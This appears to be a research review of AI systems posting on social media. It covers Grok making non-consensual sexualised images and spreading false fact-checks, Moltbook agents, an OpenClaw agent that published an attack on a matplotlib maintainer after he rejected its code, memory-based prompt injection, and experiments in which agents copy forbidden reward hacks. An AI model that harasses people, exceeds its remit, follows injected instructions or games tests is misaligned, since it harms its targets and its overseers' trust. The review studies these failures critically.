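| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million in eleven days |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Those posted by @grok that day | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |

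The last three figures work out at about 270,000, 200,000 and 160,000 images a day, which is reasonably close given that they use different definitions and cover different days. A much smaller figure also circulated. Indicator reports that the company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, but this counted only the Grok images Copyleaks had observed.

### X's restrictions and whether they worked

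On 9 January, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images for people who didn't pay. Paying users made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' sample before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction" instead of removing the capability. *Grok'd*, a quick analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit that investigates online abuse, described one advantage of the paywall. A person who has given billing details is easier to identify and can't return so easily after a ban, but this only helps if X bans people.

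On 14 January X went further and announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) confirmed that the block also covered paying users. According to DW and PBS, X also promised to stop all users from generating such images where they are illegal.

In AI Forensics' samples, about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing in late December, and fewer than 10% did on 13 and 14 January. Most of this drop came before the second announcement, so the announced block can't have caused all of it. The paywall would have reduced the number of images, but the percentage only if paying users wanted different pictures from other users. X may have started filtering requests a few days before it announced the block.

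After the block, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in other close-fitting clothes. Some pictures that Grok had already posted stayed online, and on 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still public on X.

Nine Reuters reporters tested the new limits by sending Grok dozens of prepared requests, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, while systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. These rates measure how often Grok complied with determined testers, apparently mostly in its private chat,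 and not how often the public account posted such pictures. Particle.news also cites the Indian publication MediaNama, which saw the public account still undressing women in pictures for some paying users but not for others.

The problem continued into the summer on a smaller scale. In April, NBC News found dozens of sexualised AI images of real women that users had posted on X in the previous month. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Wired found more on Grok's own website in June, and that the material disappeared shortly afterwards. By then, Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new limits worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that an EU ban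 on nudification tools took effect only in December 2026.

### What two million conversations contained

Fontana and colleagues studied what Grok posted in public after the restrictions. They used ten accounts to open Grok's page of replies at random times of day and saved the roughly twenty conversations that appeared each time. They collected 2,039,067 conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the team could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

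The team counted a conversation as abuse if a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made one. They gave each conversation, with its images, to Qwen3.5, an openly available model that can read text and pictures, and it flagged 2,643. One researcher then checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, so about four in ten of the flags were wrong. The team used only one person for this check because the material was disturbing.

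In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Leaving these out lowers the total from 1,526 to 1,469, and the share of image conversations from 3.05% to 2.94%. Users can falsely claim or deny being the person in a photo, so even the lower figure isn't a certain count of non-consensual images.

To find out what the model had missed, three researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. They agreed fairly well, with scores of about 0.73 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They differed mainly over whether a picture showed a real person and whether it was intimate. The model found more than 98% of the requests in this group that a majority of the researchers had labelled abusive.

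That result is weaker than it sounds because the model had flagged half of the test conversations, but only 2,643 in the full data, leaving about 47,400 unflagged. If it was wrong about one in 100 of these unflagged conversations, it missed about 470 cases, and the true rate would be about 4% instead of 3%. A test on 100 unflagged conversations is too small to rule this out.

The abuse had a single target in 85.9% of the confirmed conversations, and 80.9% of all targets were feminine-presenting, meaning that they looked like women or girls in the picture or its context. People checked the model's classifications and found them 96% accurate for the number of targets and 99.5% accurate for how the targets presented.

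The model was much worse at identifying the targets' roles. It classed 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, but it gave the right role in only 52% of the cases that people checked. The human checkers also often disagreed, since a photo and a short profile rarely show whether somebody is a minor influencer or simply has an account. Fontana and colleagues call 22.7% a conservative figure because private people may be hidden in other categories. But the model also classed some other people as private individuals, so the true share could be lower. Users still clearly did not target only famous people. In Bouchaud's earlier collection, which covered all kinds of images, only 6% showed a public figure that the software could recognise.

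In three-quarters of the abusive conversations, users combined two or more kinds of edit, such as changes to clothing, pose or setting. Many of these edits would be harmless in another picture, so the wording of a request alone often doesn't show whether it is abusive.

Only 839 of the 19,998 users who asked for images had at least one confirmed case. Most of them had just one, but the 170 who had more than one accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3%, or about 34 cases each.

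### Why a small share can mean many victims

The 2.94% figure covers only conversations in which Grok made an image, about one in 40 of the total. Of all 2,039,067 sampled conversations, 1,469 were abusive, or about one in 1,400 (0.07%).

But if Grok was still posting 13,000 replies an hour, as it was in August 2025, 0.07% would be more than 200 abusive conversations a day, or around 8,000 over the 37 days of the study. The number of victims would be smaller, because some people were targeted repeatedly. Two American entertainers each appeared in 28 of the sampled conversations.

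The classifier in the @GrokSet study flagged a similar share of Grok's written replies, 0.09%, but many of those were swearing that the user had invited. Most of the harm from the sexualised images fell on people who had not taken part in the conversation.

By the same arithmetic, Grok would have made images in about 8,000 public conversations a day, compared with about 490,000 images a day at the peak in January. Even if Grok's overall traffic had tripled since August, the fall would be about 95%. The restrictions and fading interest together therefore seem to have ended the flood of images. Fontana and colleagues can't tell whether the restrictions made Grok refuse a larger share of abusive requests, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions and counted only requests that succeeded.

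### What users learned from one another

xAI had given Grok the ability to undress people in images, and nothing in this episode suggests that Grok learned it from users. Someone with a new account and an empty thread could have got the same result. Users did learn from each other what to ask. In 2016, Tay's repeat command had spread after somebody posted instructions on 4chan. On X, each successful request stayed in public above the picture, so any reader could see that the wording worked and copy it.

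This explanation of the surge is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. CIR collected 1,625 requests for abusive images during one hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording, including dozens of nearly identical requests. Some users were evidently copying. But CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which made its sample more alike than the requests as a whole. The requests were also short, and people who want the same thing often choose the same few words independently.

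In a more telling example from Bouchaud, a teenager had posted a picture of herself and asked Grok for a harmless change. Other users replied with requests, several of them sexual or degrading, and Grok complied. These users could see in the thread what Grok had done for the others. Even so, the photo itself may have attracted them, or they may have come from a group that was already harassing her.

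Imitation could also explain the growth after Musk's posts, but so could the new feature and the news coverage, which both reached millions of people at about the same time. Imitation explains less by February and March, because more than half of the confirmed cases came from repeat requesters, who could learn what worked from their own earlier attempts.

A better test would compare threads in which Grok granted the first abusive request with similar threads in which it didn't reply. Grok left more than a third of all requests unanswered in August 2025, so there should be plenty of both. If the first group attracted more new requesters, people were probably learning what to ask from the successful requests. X could test this more directly, because it can tell which users had seen a successful reply before they made their own request. Fontana and colleagues applied for official access to data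 on Grok in late 2025, but X turned them down.

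## How a chatbot's posts spread and gain authority

Very few people read a typical reply from Grok, but some of its mistakes have reached more than a million people. A chatbot's post can gain influence because people share it, because readers trust a machine's answer, or because later replies reuse what it says. Researchers have good data on sharing, some on trust, and very little on reuse.

### The small audience for most replies

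The median English reply that Mei and colleagues tracked had 20 views after 48 hours, while the median post that opened a thread had 39,304. Three-quarters of the replies had no likes, and 95.2% had no reposts. In Bobek and colleagues' sample from earlier in 2025, the median reply had 44 views and no likes.

Much of this comes from the position and timing of Grok's replies, not from Grok being a machine. The replies sit far down in threads, and in Mei's data users tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most people had moved on. Migliarini and colleagues made a fairer comparison by leaving out the opening posts and comparing Grok with people who replied in the same conversations. They found that Grok's replies drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's.

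Migliarini's team suspects that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity discourage people from engaging with it. A simpler explanation for the gap in replies is that people often have nothing to add once their question is answered, whereas another person's opinion invites an argument. That would also explain why the gap in likes is so much smaller.

The replies in the @GrokSet data averaged 38.8 likes, about fifty times the average in Mei's sample. Mei's team collected replies throughout the day, in proportion to how much people were using Grok. Migliarini's team acknowledges that its method may have favoured busy threads, so its comparison of Grok with people probably reflects busier threads than those Grok usually replies in.

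A chatbot's replies can get many views in total even if most get few. Mei's average was 147 views per reply, far above the median, because a few replies get most of the views. At 13,000 replies an hour, that would be about 46 million views a day if replies in other languages averaged as many views.

### How a few posts reach millions

A chatbot's reply usually spreads beyond its thread when someone with a larger audience repeats it. After a gunman shot firefighters in Idaho, Grok claimed that the suspect had faced a felony assault charge and had pleaded guilty to a lesser one. PolitiFact found nothing to support this, and the local authorities found no criminal record. Other accounts repeated the claims, and one of their posts got 1.8 million views, whereas a typical Grok reply gets about 20.

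When an account repeats a claim from Grok, for example by posting a screenshot, X credits the views to that account. Studies that count views on Grok's own replies therefore measure its ordinary audience well but miss most of the spread of its worst failures. A reply that only 20 people saw can be the source of a screenshot that a million people see. People have little reason to share a screenshot of a correct translation, so the replies that spread this way are probably much worse than average.

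About 15% of the replies in Mei's sample had disappeared when the team checked again two days later, and in most of these cases the user's request had disappeared too. Screenshots can still circulate after such deletions, as they did with Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, and they don't show any correction that appears later in the thread.

After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong person as the suspect. Grok eventually posted that it had been wrong, but by then the person's name and face had spread widely on X. According to NDTV, one man Grok named was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, and thousands of posts called him the killer. Some of those posts may have come before Grok's, since chatbots also repeat rumours that people have started.

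Grok also produced "enhanced" versions of photos that the FBI had released. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one that distorted the man's face and clothing, making it more likely to mislead than help people trying to identify him. The office then warned that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced, but for a while it had a police agency's name attached.

### Asking Grok to settle arguments

Many users ask Grok to check whether claims are true. Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of interactions as fact-checking, and Bobek and colleagues classed 17.8% of requests as attempts to verify something. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a bot from the search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. By the paper's definition of fact-checking, these requests made up 7.6% of all interactions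 with the two bots. Mei's team could put one exchange in several categories, which partly explains its higher figure.

Some of the disputes have no factual answer. In one exchange in the @GrokSet data, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok picked one. Users also try to get Grok to support their side. Mei's team saw requests that began with phrases like "isn't it the case that", and users who quoted an old Grok post as evidence instead of asking again. But the team saw little flattery from Grok, which often defended an answer that a user disliked.

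S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online because they don't think of machines as partisan. Renault and colleagues tested part of this claim in an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. However, participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a check came from Grok, which did not happen with checks from Perplexity.

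Some Americans evidently think of Grok as partisan. The experiment shows only that people believe fact-checks written by a machine, not that they believe them because a machine wrote them. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same text, labelled as a chatbot's for some and as a stranger's for others.

### How good the answers are

Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate 100 posts that the bots had also rated. Grok's public account agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The professionals agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so Grok was not necessarily wrong whenever it disagreed with them. The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked and opposite ratings to 13.6%.

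A later version of the comparison reports results more favorable to Grok. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites its results for 188 posts, where the Grok 3 model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The earlier version found that Grok's models did better when researchers queried them directly than when the public account answered, so the two versions' figures may not measure quite the same thing.

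Grok also competes with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections to posts on X. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The bots' ratings mostly matched the notes on which posts were misleading, but the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had marked as misleading.

The notes are rare and slow to appear. In Bobek's data, the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post, while Grok answered within minutes of a request. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok whether something was true or correct. After leaving out replies and deleted posts, they found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts users had asked about.

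Grok can also reassure people who doubt something true. Of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming that posts in the study were accurate, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing under the posts.

The 51.4% is based on Grok's own judgment, so it doesn't establish how many of the posts were true. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample, and its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Grok is therefore very unlikely to have been guessing at random, though two models that read the same web pages can make the same mistake. Readers often can't easily check for themselves, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

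Some researchers worry that quick answers from Grok discourage volunteers from writing notes. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected earlier trends forward and found fewer notes, contributors and ratings than expected in the three months after Grok's launch. Bobek and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of Grok requests under a post and whether the post got a helpful note. Both results could be right, because volunteers may lose interest in notes overall without avoiding the posts Grok has answered. But other things changed on X in those months, and projecting a trend can't rule them out as causes of the shortfall.

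### Fewer personal attacks

People who correct others on X may draw less abuse if they call on Grok to do it. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) compared 100 corrections on five contentious topics, half made through Grok and half by people directly. Within 24 hours, 72% of the direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of those made through Grok had.

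That is a very large difference for such a small study. People reply less often to Grok than to each other, but if attacks had fallen only in proportion to replies, about half of Grok's corrections would still have drawn one. However, users chose which method to use, and those who tag Grok may be more polite to begin with. Asking "is this true?" is also less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. With only 50 corrections in the Grok group, the true rate of attacks could be as high as about 6%. Mei and colleagues found that users criticised Grok's own behaviour in 7.9% of interactions.

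Asking Grok may be a good way for a bystander to correct a false claim without starting an argument, if Grok's answer is right.

### The Boston protest footage

On 18 October 2025, large crowds joined "No Kings" protests against President Trump across the United States, and MSNBC showed aerial footage of the one in Boston. Grok repeatedly told users on X that the footage was from 2017. Writing for BBC Verify two days later, Copeland, Ma and Malhotra traced the claim to a draft Community Note that volunteers had not approved. The draft listed three links about protests in 2017, but none of them showed that the footage was old.

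An AI program had written the draft note. X had allowed AI note-writers since September, and CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified this one as "Zesty Walnut Grackle", one of the system's top contributors. Only some users could see the draft on X, but screenshots of it and of Grok's replies spread widely. Pro-Trump influencers shared them as proof that the protesters were lying about the size of the crowds. Senator Ted Cruz asked why Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017".

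PolitiFact confirmed that the footage was real by finding similar views from four Boston television stations and one in New Hampshire. Cruz's post later disappeared. None of these reports gives total views, and CJR attributes Cruz's post to the draft note, not to Grok, so it is hard to say how many people Grok itself misled. Grok probably contributed mainly by falsely confirming the note. Somebody who doubted the note and asked Grok would have got the same answer from what looked like a second source.

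Grok eventually corrected the claim and cited BBC Verify after one of its journalists posted about the footage on X. But correcting Grok doesn't always work. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran in March 2026, which Grok identified as a 2017 wildfire in California. Users attached notes to Grok's reply and posted footage of the wildfire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told Grok to revise its answer, but it repeated that the clip showed the wildfire. By then the thread contained several of Grok's wrong answers, which may have made another one more likely.

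Both mistakes made people doubt something true. Community Notes are poorly suited to undoing that doubt, because a note could appear under Grok's mistaken reply but not under the genuine video to confirm that it was real.

People rely on Grok most just after news breaks, when it has few reliable reports to search and many rumours. RTÉ counted 1.8 million mentions of Grok on the first day of the war with Iran, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. Indicator concludes that Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong over large numbers of posts, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or images of war.

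### When a chatbot's words come back

Grok's posts in a thread become part of the context for its later replies there. In Mei's sample, 49.6% of requests came deep in a conversation, and some of those conversations already contained replies from Grok. Nobody has measured how often an earlier mistake changed a later answer.

A chatbot can also find its own earlier words through search and repeat them. According to xAI, this happened with "MechaHitler" when users asked Grok 4 for its surname. In the Boston case, Grok used another program's unsupported statement as evidence. Copeland and colleagues write only that Grok's claim "appears to have been sourced" from the draft note, and Grok could instead have found it in posts by people who had shared the screenshots.

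Grok will probably encounter more text of this kind. CJR found that eight AI note-writers produced 5% to 10% of the publicly visible notes each day in autumn 2025. Indicator found that the AI share of notes rated helpful rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January. These notes have at least passed a vote by human readers, unlike the Boston draft, but there is no such check when chatbots answer one another directly.

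Grok may be trained on its own posts, but this is still only a suspicion. RTÉ reports that xAI trained every version after the first on users' posts, but does not report whether the data included Grok's posts. xAI could easily leave out everything from the @grok account, but it would have more trouble finding posts in which people quote or paraphrase Grok or paste its answers as their own.

A chatbot can repeat a mistake without having been trained on its earlier posts. In August 2025, Grok told users that a news agency's photo of a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza showed a child in Yemen in 2018. People then accused a French member of parliament of spreading disinformation for sharing the photo. When users challenged Grok, it defended its answer, and it gave the same answer the next day. xAI probably did not retrain the model overnight, so either the model made the same error again or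 a search turned up posts that repeated it.

A better test would start with a false claim that Grok was the first to make. With search turned off, researchers could ask about it in two models, one trained before Grok's post and one trained after. If only the newer model repeated the claim, it probably learned it from text that appeared after the older one was trained, though that text might have come from people who believed Grok rather than from Grok's own account.

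## Accounts that decide for themselves when to post

Grok answers in public when a user tags it, so a person chooses when and in which thread it posts. An agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions, can post when nobody has tagged it and can choose where to post and what to post about. GPT-4chan posted unasked in 2022, but only on one forum. By early 2026, people could give an agent its own accounts, let it use other software and leave it running for days.

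### The posting cycle

Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers. A timer wakes the agent at regular intervals, a feature called a heartbeat. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the interval is usually four hours or more on Moltbook, a forum for agents.

The software then assembles a context for the language model, much as X does for Grok, but it adds files from the owner's computer. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) lists three: SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and beliefs, HEARTBEAT.md contains instructions for when it wakes, and MEMORY.md holds notes from earlier sessions. The agent also fetches the latest posts from the forum.

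The model decides what to do by writing text. It may write a command to publish a comment under a certain post, or that nothing needs doing. The software carries out any command and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next step. Before the session ends, the model can save new notes to the files, which the software will load the next time the timer goes off.

The owner set the timer and usually wrote at least part of the files, so the agent chooses within instructions a person gave it. 10a Labs calls this "delegated agency". The forum also has some influence, because its ranking of posts determines what the agent reads.

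### How one hostile post can affect many later ones

Suppose an agent posts about local transport. At 8 a.m. it reads a popular post saying that the people of Quillham have soup for brains, and it saves a note that readers enjoy soup jokes about Quillham. At noon it runs again and finds a question about Quillham's library. The insulting post is no longer in the feed, but the note is in the agent's context and makes it more likely to mention soup in its reply.

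An agent that wakes every four hours will read that note 42 times in a week, although it read the post only once. The model doesn't change, so the owner can undo the damage by deleting the note. But by then the agent may have saved other notes, such as a record that its soup joke got 30 upvotes, and the owner has to find those too.

Stored notes also make it harder to tell what caused a bad post. The empty-thread test that works for Grok can mislead with an agent that keeps notes, because the agent carries them into the new thread and may repeat the insult even though the model has learned nothing. Its owner would have to run a copy with blank notes to check whether the notes were the cause.

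An attacker can also write a post that instructs the agent to save something, a prompt injection whose effects outlast the session. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md makes this more serious because it includes an invitation for the model to update its own description: "This file is yours to evolve." A stranger's post could in principle change the agent's personality.

### Truth Terminal and the owner who chose its posts

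Truth Terminal, one of the first accounts to become famous as an independent agent, had a lot of human help. It began posting on X in June 2024. Its creator, the researcher Andy Ayrey, had fine-tuned an open model, Llama 70B, on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. That October, traders created a cryptocurrency in response to its posts. The tokens set aside for Truth Terminal rose in value to more than a million dollars, and some people called it the first AI millionaire.

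Ayrey wrote in July 2024 that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", in a post that Know Your Meme reproduces. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview after the price rise, he still described selecting among branches (alternative continuations of the model's text) and steering the model towards novel ones. Readers saw only the branches he selected, so the account probably looked wittier and more purposeful than the model was. It is unclear whether Ayrey kept approving every post after July 2024.

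Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* objects that an account like this cannot prove its autonomy, since a person has to paste in its posts or keep its password. Nous Research built an account whose password stayed inside secure hardware that no person could open. This setup can show that nobody else posted under the name, but the developers still wrote the program and its instructions.

### Moltbook's first weeks

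On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site resembling Reddit. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. More than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, according to Li, and by 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many took part. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows that the site's home page listed more than 2.8 million registered agents in February. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found that about 185,000 active agents had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

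The security company Wiz soon discovered that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for agents, along with 35,000 email addresses and private messages. It also reports that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents then registered, or roughly 88 agents per person. Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Moltbook had "no mechanism to verify" whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script.

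The flaw let an outsider post as any agent on the site. Outsiders could presumably also have altered existing posts, which thousands of agents would have read and perhaps taken notes on. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and came back on 3 February, when every agent had to log in again.

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and that OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, the month before. Within days of the purchase, new terms of service made users fully responsible for what their agents did, according to Digital Today.

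### What the agents posted

Much of the discussion was about how the agents themselves worked. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and sorted the 4,943 most discussed posts by subject. The largest group was about how to keep memories from one session to the next, followed by complaints about Moltbook's points system. Other agents introduced themselves, traded tips on automation or discussed the price of Bitcoin.

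10a Labs also had a language model classify all the posts by the harm they might do, putting each in the most serious category that applied.

| Category | Examples | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary discussion | 81.72% |
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | False authority, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of passwords, harmful commands | 1.48% |

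The toxic share is about forty times the 0.09% in the @GrokSet data, but the two studies used different classifiers, so the figures aren't really comparable. The manipulative share is the least reliable. 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad, and its experts disagreed with the model most often on it.

A few people could also change these percentages a lot. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns, one of which published about 5,000 posts in one minute. Li found four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the usual gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests one person ran them all from a script.

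The malicious posts were few but may have been the most dangerous, because OpenClaw agents can open files and run commands on their owners' computers. Some posts tried to get agents to reveal passwords or install untrusted software. They appeared among ordinary technical advice, where an agent looking for help would read them.

Moltbook had the usual tools for discouraging bad posts, but agents hardly used them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found almost no downvotes and no sign of agents enforcing rules on one another. Agents also seldom held conversations. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time.

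That leaves limited room for agents to learn from each other, though they did copy. Li cites an earlier study by Lin and colleagues in which about a third of messages duplicated a few viral templates. A script could have produced many of these, so the figure doesn't show how often agents imitated each other. Within conversations, imitation seems to have faded fast. Li estimates that when an opening post was written under human influence, its character lost half its strength in 0.58 of a step down the reply chain, which would leave about 30% after one full step. The estimate comes from 267 threads, the only ones deep enough to measure.

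### Did the alarming posts show independent intent?

The posts that made headlines claimed that agents were conscious, declared humanity obsolete, proposed a secret language or founded a religion called Crustafarianism. Many readers took them as signs that the agents had formed aims of their own. But Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety non-profit, found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook.

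Li used the timing of posts to try to work out who was behind the real ones. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person will tell it to post at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. If the gaps are 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, the result is about 0.2. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 but the result is 1.3.

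Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1 and the rest were in between. None of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. The founding post of Crustafarianism came from an account that posted at irregular intervals.

However, the method penalises agents for being selective. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and has the same probability p of posting each time. Its score is then √(1 − p). An agent that posts on one waking in four scores 0.87, and it would have to post on more than three in four to score below 0.5. An agent that decides for itself when to post can therefore easily fall outside Li's autonomous group, while a person's script that posts every hour will be included.

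This matters most for the anti-human manifestos. The account that posted the first one scored 0.881, about what an agent would score if it posted just under a quarter of the times it woke, so the timing can't show whether a person prompted it. Scores well above 1 are harder to explain this way, though an agent might also produce them by posting in bursts in response to something in its feed, or by falling silent while its owner's computer was off.

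Li treats the shutdown as a separate test, since owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, as might happen if they had depended on a few people's efforts. But Li is inconsistent about which agents came back first, writing in one place that irregular accounts dominated the first six hours because people were operating them, and in another that regular agents returned first because they didn't need reconnecting. Anti-human posts could also have fallen because people had tired of a joke.

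Agents on Moltbook kept writing about "my human". Moltbook's own instructions are a better explanation for this than people directing the posts or agents choosing the theme independently, because a file that Moltbook gave every agent suggested sharing something they had helped their human with.

Even if a model wrote a manifesto without prompting, that would not show that it intended to act on it. Language models are trained on many stories about machines turning on people, and a forum where AIs discuss consciousness encourages them to write another. Evidence of intent would come from an agent's later actions, such as saving a plan in its notes, returning to it over several sessions and taking steps its owner hadn't asked for. To show shared intent, a group of agents would also have to reply to one another, which they seldom did. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) calls the gap between the appearance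 of a society and the reality an "illusion of sociality".

The published studies rely on posts, comments and their timing. Without the agents' files and their owners' messages, nobody can rule out that a few agents pursued goals of their own. But the posts are weak evidence of this, and people clearly wrote or prompted many of them.

### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

In the same month, an agent outside Moltbook did take several steps against a particular person. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a person to take responsibility for new code and the volunteers had set this task aside for beginners.

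The agent researched Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes its claim that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". Willison (2026) reports that the agent then posted a link to the attack under the rejected code, with the comment "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent later published an apology.

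In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its post rather than the full exchange. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up, and had to withdraw the article.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs, blog often and manage its own reminders. When it reported a comment, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing of the complaints, the owner told the agent only that "you should act more professional".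 The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but "did" is probably a slip for "did not", because the lines around it are denials. The owner also published the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It didn't mention attacking anyone. The owner didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent may therefore have written some of the instructions that provoked it, perhaps after reading other agents' posts, but nobody has published earlier versions of the file.

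Shambaugh found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but a person could have sent it a one-line order at any point. Willison similarly objected that an owner can easily prompt an agent to do such things while staying in full control. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The owner's messages to the agent would settle most of this uncertainty.

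In both of the first two cases, a model wrote the attack and nobody outside could stop it from being posted. The owner's instructions had removed the only step where a person might have read it before it was posted.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Moltbook's records can't easily show whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another, because people and scripts posted alongside them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this directly with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass only by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade.

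In an experiment by Vaid, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it most often when it was labelled "accepted", but more than half copied it even when it was labelled "rejected".

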